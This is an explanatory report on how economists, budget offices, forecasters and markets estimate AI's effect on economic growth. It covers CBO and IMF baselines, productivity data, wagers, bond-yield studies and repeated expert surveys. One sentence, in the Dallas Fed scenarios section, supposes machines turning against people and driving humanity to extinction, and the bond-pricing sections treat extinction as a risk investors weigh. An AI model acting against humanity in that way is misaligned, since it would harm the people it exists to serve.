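Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts for the government's budget, cut its forecast for medium-term productivity growth in November 2025 by 0.3 percentage points, to 1.0% a year, even though AI was improving. British productivity had disappointed forecasters for more than a decade, including the OBR, which had repeatedly expected a recovery. Any gains it expected from AI were too small to prevent the cut.

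The IMF kept most of AI's possible effect outside its baseline forecast. Its *World Economic Outlook* update of January 2026 forecast world growth of 3.3% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2027. Separately, it estimated that AI could add up to 0.3 points to world growth in 2026 and between 0.1 and 0.8 points a year in the medium term, depending on how quickly countries adopted AI and how well they prepared for it. Even the upper estimate would leave the world economy growing at around 4% a year. The IMF also warned that growth would suffer if investors lost confidence in AI.

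The OECD and ECB estimates for AI are similar in size, so the international bodies disagree much less than growth theorists do.

### What a baseline can show

A baseline projection shows what an institution is prepared to let other people plan with, but it is a poor guide to everything its economists consider possible. CBO sets its projections in the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law (CBO, 2026). A small chance of explosive growth therefore barely affects them, and CBO does not try to predict the laws Congress might pass if AI put millions of people out of work.

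Baselines also change slowly because institutions update them on a schedule. CBO's economic forecast of February 2026 reflects developments up to 3 December 2025, and the next full forecast is due in early 2027. Advances in AI during 2026 therefore could not affect the official ten-year outlook that Congress used for most of that year. An unchanged forecast over those months is weak evidence that CBO's economists had not changed their minds.

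Budget offices also have reason to be cautious because if CBO assumes an AI boom that does not arrive, tax revenue falls short and the government has to borrow more than it planned. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that growth projections increasingly treat AI's gains as already material, though the evidence is too thin to settle whether they are. Other risks get more attention in budget planning. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) tests four changes in the economy, each of which increases deficits by between $166 billion and $379 billion over ten years.

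CBO publishes ranges around its central forecast, and sees roughly a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9%. Its range to 2036 is for GDP without adjusting for inflation, which it expects to grow by 2.7% to 5.1% a year. If inflation averages 2%, real growth would be about 0.7% to 3.1% a year. The administration's 3.0% is near the top of that range, so CBO's figures imply a modest but real chance of such growth.

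Growth of 10% or more is so far outside the range that the published figures give almost no information about its probability. Such ranges are based on how the economy has behaved in the past, and the American record includes recessions and booms but no technology that could replace most human work. They are useful for judging the chance of a decade that is strong by historical standards, but much less so for an unprecedented one.

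### Official scenarios of faster AI

Institutions and their economists can use scenarios to explore larger effects of AI without changing their baseline forecasts. Most of these scenarios still have mild effects compared with growth models in which AI takes over most work.

Dynan and her co-authors consider four possibilities for the next 30 years. In the first three, AI adds 0.5 points a year to TFP growth beyond what CBO assumes, which makes GDP 10% higher after two decades and 16% higher after three. In the fourth and most extreme, AI adds a full point a year, the unemployment rate rises by two points and labour force participation falls by four, while all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population.

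An extra percentage point of growth every year would make the economy about a third larger after 30 years than it would otherwise be. With explosive growth, that increase would take little more than one year. The economists do not present even their fourth scenario as an upper limit, and they assign no probabilities to the scenarios, which they think would be exceedingly difficult.

Their calculations also show why AI would matter to a budget office even if growth stayed ordinary. In the first scenario, federal debt reaches about 136% of GDP after 30 years, instead of 175%. Of the 39-point improvement, 30 points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices rather than wages. Congress might well respond by raising benefits, which would undo much of the improvement.

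Economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve examined a larger boom, in which the annual deficit could fall from about 6% of GDP to as low as 2% by 2036 (Bove, 2026, *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*). CBO projects a 2036 deficit of $3.1 trillion, or 6.7% of GDP, so a fall to 2% would reduce that year's deficit by about $2.2 trillion. The article's headline misleadingly describes this as a reduction in the national debt.

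Other effects of AI could then erase more than half of the saving. Better medicine could add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036, all drawing benefits. Income could also shift from wages to profits and capital gains, which the government taxes less heavily. The Budget Lab at Yale likewise found limited benefits for the public finances under current tax policies, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

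In a February 2025 speech, *Artificial Intelligence: Hypothetical Scenarios for the Future*, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described one scenario in which AI brings gradual but widespread gains and another in which it transforms the economy. He did not give growth rates or dates for either.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published the most extreme official scenarios. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (2025), Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr plotted several paths for American income per person. In the one they took most seriously, AI makes growth slightly faster for a decade. They also plotted two paths for a singularity, in which machines surpass human intelligence. Income soars in one as AI ends scarcity, and falls to zero in the other because machines turn against people and humanity goes extinct.

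Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for giving much weight to either extreme, a limitless boom or extinction. Their chart nevertheless includes both outcomes, which a baseline forecast cannot show because their average would be meaningless for planning.

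## Productivity data, wagers and market prices

Most forecasts of AI's economic effects are for the 2030s or later, so nobody can check them yet. Some also covered the years since 2023, and American productivity statistics now offer a partial test of those forecasts. Economists have also bet money on future growth and tried to infer investors' expectations from bond prices.

### American productivity since 2023

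Output per hour in the United States grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, according to Syverson's essay for the Economic Innovation Group. The figures for the pandemic years in between are hard to interpret, partly because businesses shed their less skilled workers first, which temporarily raised average productivity. If productivity growth stays at 2.2% for a decade, GDP per person will be 7% higher than it would have been at the old rate. But productivity grew even faster in the boom of 1995 to 2004.

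Productivity growth shows no clear sign of accelerating further. Productivity rose 2.7% in 2024 (Marketplace, *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, 2025) and 2.1% in 2025 (Truflation, *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions*). It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), but only 2.1% over the year to that quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), so growth in the other three quarters averaged an annual rate of about 1.6%.

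Productivity growth figures for single quarters are unreliable. The first estimate for the last quarter of 2025 was 2.8%, according to investingLive's *Unit labor costs for Q4*, but revised figures for pay and labour costs imply a rate of about 1.8%.

Total factor productivity growth also rose, from 0.6% a year between 2007 and 2019 to 1.0% a year between 2019 and 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Extra equipment per worker, such as the servers in new data centres, therefore can't explain the whole improvement.

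### Whether AI caused the pickup

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on national productivity appeared small so far, and that the pickup in productivity probably reflected factors that predated the spread of generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. They think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

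Syverson makes a similar argument based on timing. The acceleration began in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, when investment in AI was still small compared with the economy. The timing fits better with a change that began during the pandemic, when Americans started changing jobs and founding businesses more often. But he adds that AI could be contributing now even if something else started the acceleration, and that this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

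If AI were responsible, productivity should have improved most in the industries that use it most. Syverson calculated how much each industry's contribution to national productivity growth changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25, and compared that change with the share of the industry's firms that had adopted AI, weighted by firm size. Industries with more AI tended to improve more, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, with a large improvement and little AI. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns that it is risky to drop an industry because it doesn't fit the pattern.

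Another Federal Reserve analysis, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), gives less support to an AI effect on productivity. It sorts industries by their exposure to AI and shows that productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services. However, the differences between groups have been fairly stable over time, so these may be industries where productivity always grows faster. A widening gap would be better evidence, and Soto, Thieu and Allen list it among the signs of a broader economic change to watch for.

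Goldman Sachs also found no meaningful economy-wide link between AI and productivity. Lichtenberg (March 2026) reported the bank's analysis of company earnings in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*. Firms that had measured AI's effect on particular tasks had a median productivity gain of around 30%, mainly in customer support and software development. Only 10% of S&P 500 companies had quantified AI's effect on such tasks, and those with good results had more reason to publish them.

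These two findings are compatible. Suppose customer support and software development made up 4% of the economy's costs. A 30% productivity gain there would raise national productivity by only about 1%, and an increase that small, spread over several years, would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) also found that surveyed American executives reported larger improvements from AI than the measured gains.

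Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford is the best-known economist on the other side. In a *Financial Times* article in early 2026, he argued that the 2025 data showed the United States moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", in which earlier work on AI starts to show up as measurable output. Andrew McAfee supports him in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, though he admits that "probably here" would have been more accurate. Both men co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

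McAfee also quotes a more precise version from Daniel Rock, an economist and another founder of the company. Rock thinks the AI now visible in the statistics is the machine learning of the 2010s, which firms have had years to build into their work, and that generative AI is too new to show up. This would explain why the acceleration began before ChatGPT. It also means Rock agrees with the Federal Reserve's economists about generative AI, the subject of most recent forecasts.

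Indeed Hiring Lab offers the less hopeful explanation that employers may be getting more work out of the same staff. Average weekly hours have stayed at around 34 for three years while output has risen. Such gains end once workers have no spare capacity, whereas gains from better technology can continue.

### How the J-curve hides gains

Brynjolfsson's two phases come from the productivity J-curve, which he developed with Rock and Syverson. In a simple example, a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a day, and it moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI for a year. The national accounts don't count the redesign as output, so measured output falls to 95 units a day and measured productivity drops by 5%. The next year the five return to their old jobs and the new methods raise everyone's output by 8%. The firm now makes 108 units a day, so its measured productivity rises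 by almost 14%, though the real improvement is 8%.

Syverson and his co-authors found that earlier technologies could have distorted measured national productivity by a total of more than 10%. Syverson thinks it is too early to know where AI is on its own productivity J-curve.

The theory makes forecasts harder to test, because weak productivity growth can mean that firms are investing heavily in AI, and strong growth can mean that the investment has paid off. Under the theory, though, generative AI can't be the reason productivity has improved if firms are still near the start of their investment in it, because that investment should be making measured productivity look worse. Brynjolfsson's reading therefore depends either on older forms of AI, as Rock says, or on generative AI having passed through its investment phase in about three years, which would be very fast compared with electricity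 or computers.

### Which forecasts expected a visible effect by now

The table compares several forecasts with the pickup in labour productivity growth of about 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points a year. The dates and some of the figures come from Cunningham.

| Forecast or scenario | AI's effect on yearly productivity growth | Compared with the pickup |
|---|---|---|
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 1.7 points, from a one-time gain spread evenly over ten years | Much larger |
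| Bank for International Settlements scenario, 2024 | 1.5 points for the next decade | Much larger |
| Aghion and Bunel's historical comparisons, 2024 | 0.8 to 1.3 points over the next decade | Larger |
| OECD for the United States, 2024 | 0.4 to 0.9 points | Similar, if AI caused most of the pickup |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | About 0.1 points | Too small to detect |
| Goldman Sachs's baseline, 2023 | 0.1 points in 2027 | Too small to detect |
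| Penn Wharton, 2025 | Peak of 0.2 points in 2032 | Too small to detect |

The highest estimates look too early. With underlying growth of 1.5%, a steady gain of 1.7 points a year would have produced growth of 3.2%, a point more than the United States has had. But economists usually spread a gain evenly for convenience, and most would expect it to start slowly. The Bank for International Settlements was exploring an assumption rather than making a forecast. The gain could still be as large as estimated but begin later.

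The data are consistent with Acemoglu's estimate, but they are weak evidence for it, because an effect of 0.1 points is too small to detect in data that vary this much. AI could also have contributed more than the entire pickup, since productivity growth might have fallen below its old rate without it.

This evidence does not show whether economists who expect a takeoff in the 2040s or those who expect none are right, since both would have predicted roughly 2% growth in 2026. The data can only count against early dates, such as the GATE model's projection that growth would reach 30% a year in 2035. That projection depended on far more AI investment in 2025 than companies made.

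### Bets on growth

Bets with a deadline are a stricter test because both sides have to agree in advance on what would prove them wrong. In August 2026 the economist Ben Moll, Imas's co-author, bet the philosopher William MacAskill that the United States would not see explosive growth by the end of 2033. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill wins if real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier, and Moll wins otherwise.

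Moll staked $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000. Andrew Ho joined Moll's side with $200,000, against $25,000 each from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. The amounts rise with inflation, and no third party holds the money.

Measuring from the previous peak prevents a recovery from counting as a boom. If GDP per person fell 10% in a crash and then rose 15%, it would be only 3.5% above its old peak. Another clause excludes AI systems from the population, in case official statistics ever count them. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the government's third estimate for that quarter. They could well need that rule, because GDP grows 15.4% in 2029 in the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues published in September. If the population grew 0.5% that year, growth per person would be 14.8%, and Moll would narrowly avoid losing.

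At these odds, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. The fast-growth side presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll thinks it is lower, but the odds don't show by how much. Money is also worth less to people who have become much richer, so the $40,000 prize would be worth less to the winner in a booming economy. Someone betting on a boom should therefore want a probability well above 20%, while Moll would pay only when he could most easily afford it. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, sides with Moll but describes the disagreement as genuine on both sides.

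Moll could win under a wide range of outcomes. He would win even if the economy grew 10% a year from 2028 to 2033, which is faster than anyone in the polls of economists seemed to expect. A takeoff in 2035 would not affect the result either.

Brynjolfsson's bet with Robert Gordon of Northwestern University is about much smaller changes. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in US private nonfarm businesses grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. When they made the bet, Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s, though Syverson now puts that average at about 1.5%. Gordon has long argued that digital technology matters less than the inventions of 1870 to 1970. MIT Work of the Future describes a related view, that the burst of growth before 2004 was a one-time gain from installing computers. *The Coming Productivity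 Growth* (2021) reports that even Gordon expected the pandemic to raise productivity a little by speeding up the move to digital work.

Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Productivity grew 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2025, and at the same rate over the latest four quarters. If those figures hold, he wins as long as growth averages more than about 1.2% a year until the end of 2029. Gordon needs growth to fall below its 2007–2019 rate of 1.5%, or the official figures to be revised down.

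The bet covers productivity growth from any cause, so if the staff economists at the Federal Reserve are right, Brynjolfsson could win mostly because of changes that have little to do with generative AI. His winning would also be almost no evidence of when the economy might be transformed, because average growth of 1.8% is far short of a transformation.

The economist Bryan Caplan has made longer bets. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes one of them, made with Karnofsky, whose definition of transformative AI is still used in this field. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI has dramatically changed the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044, and Caplan decides whether that has plausibly happened. Caplan expects AI to resemble electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

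Caplan also offered a bet to Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to raise growth enormously. *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of a similar bet that Barnett had already made with Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if, by the start of 2043, world output or world energy consumption in any year is more than 30% above its previous yearly peak. Economic growth of 30% a year is the usual threshold for explosive growth. Caplan admitted in the same post that he would probably lose an earlier bet with Barnett about AI.

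### Why transformative AI should raise interest rates

Bets involve a few people, whereas millions of investors trade government bonds. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if those investors expected transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in 2040 would rather borrow and spend now than save, and people who expect AI to kill everyone by then have little reason to save either, so in both cases lenders demand a higher return.

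The standard formula is roughly:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of catastrophe − allowance for uncertainty

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone with twice as much to spend values an extra dollar half as much. An extra percentage point of expected growth then raises the interest rate by one point, as does a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If γ is 2, the extra point of growth raises the rate by two points.

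An inflation-adjusted bond that pays $100 in 20 years shows how large the effect should be. If γ is 1, impatience adds 1% a year and spending per person is certain to grow 2% a year, the bond is worth about $55 today, a yield of 3.0%. If growth instead jumps to 30% a year after ten years, people will be so rich when the bond pays out that it is worth only about $5 today. If investors see a 20% chance of that jump, the bond is worth $45 and yields 4.1%. If they see a 20% chance of extinction instead, it is worth $44 and yields 4.2%.

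A one-in-five chance of explosive growth or extinction should raise the yield on a 20-year bond by only about one percentage point. An increase that small would be hard to identify, because government borrowing and central bank policy also move long-term yields. High confidence in transformative AI would be much easier to detect. When Chow and his co-authors first made their argument, in early 2023, they concluded from low long-term rates that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. The low rates were good evidence that investors were not confident it would arrive in that period, but weaker evidence that they thought it very unlikely.

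Economists also dispute whether real interest rates follow expected growth. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) report in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that Chow and his co-authors compared countries and found higher medium-term real rates where growth was faster and where people expected faster growth. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or even negative relationship. If the earlier studies are right, low rates are weak evidence about expected growth.

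The theory allows for exceptions. If AI makes people less sure of their future income, they may save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. Rates could also fall if most of the gains go to wealthy people, who save much of their income. And an investor who is sure that everyone else is wrong might have to wait many years to profit, so prices may correct slowly.

### Bond yields around AI releases

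Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied changes in bond yields rather than their level. The July 2026 version of their paper examines yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If investors take transformative AI seriously, these releases should move even the price of government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI companies.

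Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the decline lasted about six weeks after the release. It often began 10 to 15 trading days beforehand, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. The result was strongest in the window of 15 trading days on either side of the release. In one test, which compared the release dates with randomly chosen dates, movements this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time in that window. With 30 trading days on either side, they would occur by chance 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance.

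Andrews and Farboodi then used forecasts from Metaculus, a public prediction website, to judge whether each release was good or bad news about AI progress. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, and yields fell clearly. The forecast moved later around the time of the other 13, and yields did not change significantly. The result holds when any one release is left out, but it becomes statistically insignificant when certain sets of two or three are left out.

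In the simple theory, investors should demand higher yields when they think a takeoff is nearer. Andrews and Farboodi therefore concluded in the first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) that new models had led investors to expect less growth, to worry less about extinction, or both. In the 2026 version, they estimate that, with γ at 2, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Taken literally over 30 releases, the first estimate would cut expected growth by about 1.5 points a year, most of the growth that economists normally expect. It is hard to believe that investors became that pessimistic while AI improved, and the 2026 version gives more room to other explanations.

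One possible explanation for the lower yields is that AI makes American government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances, so investors accept a lower yield even though they expect more growth. Some of Andrews and Farboodi's other results fit this explanation poorly. The price of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases, and yields on company bonds also fell when the news was good.

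Another possibility is that investors expect the gains to go mainly to people who already own many assets. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. This could be because investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but the result is based on few releases and could have other causes.

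Neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia moved much in the weeks around the releases, although AI news should affect Nvidia's shares more than government bonds. Companies' spending suggests more optimism. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter in which the size of technology firms' investment in AI implies high expected GDP growth, along with great uncertainty.

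The bond results don't point to a date either. If a release had convinced investors that a takeoff would begin around 2040, yields on bonds maturing after 2040 should have changed more than yields on shorter ones. Instead, when the news about AI was good, yields on ordinary government bonds of all maturities fell by similar amounts, and among inflation-protected bonds, yields on the shortest fell most.

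## How far economists and technologists moved from 2020 to 2026

In surveys, AI researchers usually estimate when machines will match people, while economists estimate how fast output will grow, so comparing their answers shows little about who has changed their mind. It is fairer to compare answers from the same survey, institution or person to nearly the same question at two different times. Few such pairs exist, and almost all of those from economists are about growth.

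### AI researchers' dates

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, runs the largest surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports that the date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which covered 2,778 researchers. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

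*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether this was a real change of view or just the old tendency to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) in about 15 to 25 years. Earlier answers fit that tendency badly, since researchers put human-level AI 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. If they had always given the same number of years, the predicted date would have moved later with each survey.

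The change in the dates is more reliable than the dates themselves, because the survey answers are inconsistent. Grace and her co-authors also asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. The 50% date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 69 years earlier, even though such machines could also do every job. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median researcher saw a 25% chance that machines would outperform people at everything by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

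However, the researchers' forecasts on both main questions moved earlier. The date for all occupations came forward by 48 years, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116. Economists' forecasts contain no comparable jump. AI Impacts had listed no later survey results on its blog by January 2026, so this series does not cover researchers' reactions to later models.

### Forecasting sites and company leaders

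Forecasters on Metaculus predict when someone will announce a general AI system. To count, the system must answer expert questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, assemble a complicated model car and pass a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a person. At the end of October 2022 the median forecast was 2040, according to Rose Hadshar, who compared several such forecasts. The median for another Metaculus question, with easier criteria, was 2028.

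Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, puts the median Metaculus forecast at about 50 years away in 2020 and about five years away more recently, or around 2031. If those figures are right, the predicted date moved up by about 30 years before ChatGPT came out and by only nine afterwards. The surveyed researchers changed their answers later than the Metaculus forecasters did. Metaculus forecasters are volunteers who come and go, so part of the shift could reflect changes in who took part.

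Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are easier to interpret because they come from one person and concern transformative AI itself. In 2020 she estimated a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050, and in 2022 she moved that date to 2040.

Some forecasters close to the field have recently moved much less. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, reports that the group's forecast dates had become only slightly earlier. One of its milestones is an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. This milestone covers one kind of work in one company and could arrive years before any visible change in national output.

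Company leaders have given the earliest dates. In January 2025, Dario Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Elon Musk had said in late 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025.

Their growth predictions are just as far from the economists' figures. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more within the decade. In a post that Musk endorsed, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to prepare for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which OODA Loop interprets as growth of 100% a year. Only Aschenbrenner's and Douglas's predictions reach the usual threshold for explosive growth.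 None of these people has a second, comparable growth figure on record, so it is unclear whether their views have changed.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters one question about explosive growth twice. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. The question was whether world output in any year before 2100 would exceed its previous yearly peak by more than 15%. That is half the usual threshold for explosive growth but about five times today's rate. The institute repeated the question in a survey after the tournament, without rewards or discussion.

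| Median forecast | AGI exists by 2100 (tournament) | Growth above 15% by 2100 (tournament) | Growth above 15% by 2100 (later survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 75% | 2.75% | 3% |
| All experts | 85% | 19% | 10% |
| AI experts | 87% | 25% | 5% |

Forecasters had to predict whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree that AGI existed. Neither the superforecasters' predictions nor the experts' can substitute for economists' predictions.

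The superforecasters hardly moved. The AI experts' median fell from 25% to 5%, but the first figure comes from five people and the second from 23, so it may have fallen only because the other 18 were more sceptical. This is too little evidence to conclude that AI experts came to doubt explosive growth in the months when ChatGPT appeared.

The wording also made a large difference. The later survey asked for the chance of annual growth above 15% by 2100, and the AI experts' median was 5%. It also asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as the same event, and their median was 15%. An event cannot be less likely to happen by a later date, so many of them must have responded to the words "transformative AI" rather than the definition. Surveys that ask technologists about AI and economists about GDP could show a gap for the same reason, even between people with the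 same expectations.

Like economists, the superforecasters did not assume that AGI would bring very fast economic growth. They thought AGI was likely this century but gave growth above 15% almost no chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But both had been too optimistic about some physical technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that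 year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

This record gives some support to technologists, because AI improved faster than forecasters expected, and to economists, because people were slow to build and use equipment. The record does not test the growth forecasts, which run to 2100.

### The expert panel since 2025

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was designed to make changes of view easier to follow by surveying the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from universities, industry and other fields. Only about a quarter of those who answered in February 2026 were economists.

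In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panel members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average for experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and for superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

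By spring 2026, experts on average gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10. That adds up to a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, which is close to the definition of transformative AI. But in February the panel's median expert had given only a 10% chance of US growth above 6% a year in the late 2040s. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second is a median. Still, many of these experts seem to expect either that AI will transform society without producing explosive growth, or that the fastest growth will come before 2045.

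In spring 2026, the panel also forecast when AGI would arrive. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. Allowing for the chance that it never happens, the probability passes 50% in the late 2050s.

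That is later than the 2047 date in the survey by Grace and colleagues, but it does not mean that experts became more cautious, because the panel was a different group, used a different definition, and had to predict when a majority of its own members would agree.

At least one of the panel's short-term forecasts was nearly met before the survey closed. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. On 8 May, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

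Growth expectations changed less. In February the median expert forecast American growth of 5.0% a year in the late 2040s if AI progress was rapid until 2030. In June and July the panel answered a similar question about all advanced economies in 2050, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median was again 5%. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.6% in February and above 10% in the summer. The panel may have become slightly more optimistic about the most extreme outcomes, or it may have been allowing for faster growth outside the United States.

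The panel's 23% figure for rapid AI progress by 2030 is also a poor baseline for measuring changes in its later surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute first announced the figure as the average expert's probability of rapid progress, but a reader of its *Introducing LEAP* objected that this misreported the answers. The 23% was the share of panel members whom experts expected to choose "rapid" in 2030.

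### The repeated forecasts side by side

| Source and question | Earlier answer | Later answer | Change | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technologists and forecasting sites** | | | | |
| Grace and colleagues: 50% chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) | 13 years sooner | Yes |
| Grace and colleagues: 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) | 48 years sooner | Yes |
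| Cotra: 50% chance of transformative AI | 2050 (2020) | 2040 (2022) | 10 years sooner | Yes, but only one person |
| Metaculus: median date for a general AI system | 2040 (2022) | About 2031 | About 9 years sooner | Partly: the forecasters change |
| Tournament AI experts: growth above 15% by 2100 | 25% (2022) | 5% (2022–23) | Down 20 points | No: five people, then 23 |
| **Mixed expert panel** | | | | |
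| AI's importance by 2040, on a scale up to 10 | 7.86 (2025) | 8.06 (2026) | Up 0.20 | Yes: the same people |
| Growth around 2050 if AI progress is rapid | 5.0% (February 2026) | 5% (summer 2026) | None | Partly: United States, then all advanced economies |
| **Economists** | | | | |
| Clark Center, US panel: AI will raise growth substantially | 46% agree (2023) | 46% agree (2025) | None | Partly: the second period starts sooner |
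| Clark Center, European panel: the same | 42% agree (2023) | 44% agree (2025) | Up 2 points | Partly, for the same reason |
| Goldman Sachs: American growth in the early 2030s | 2.3% (2023) | 2.3% (2025) | None | Mostly: immigration forecasts also changed |
| OECD economists: AI's yearly effect on American TFP | 0.25 to 0.6 points (2024) | 0.3 to 0.9 points (2026) | Maximum up by half | Mostly: the model became more detailed |
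| CBO: AI's yearly effect on TFP | No figure (2024) | 0.1 points (2026) | A first estimate | No |

The technologists' clearest changes are large shifts in dates, while the economists' changes are in growth estimates and amount to at most a few tenths of a percentage point. Because the questions differ so much, the table cannot show that economists are slower to change their minds in general. None of the economists in these sources was asked for a date for human-level AI, so the table would not show it if one of them now expected it 20 years sooner.

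Published estimates by different economists show no steady rise either. In Cunningham's list, which runs to September 2025, the highest estimate below 10 points a year is one of the earliest, from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in May 2023. None of the later task-based estimates exceeds 1.3 points a year. The largest figures in the list, 18 and 30 points, come from models that assume or derive near-complete automation. Professional economists built one and an AI research organisation built the other, so the gap between high and low estimates is not simply a gap between economists and technologists. Epoch AI wrote in June 2025 that the debate over AI's economic effects had "shown no sign of convergence".

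### Individual economists

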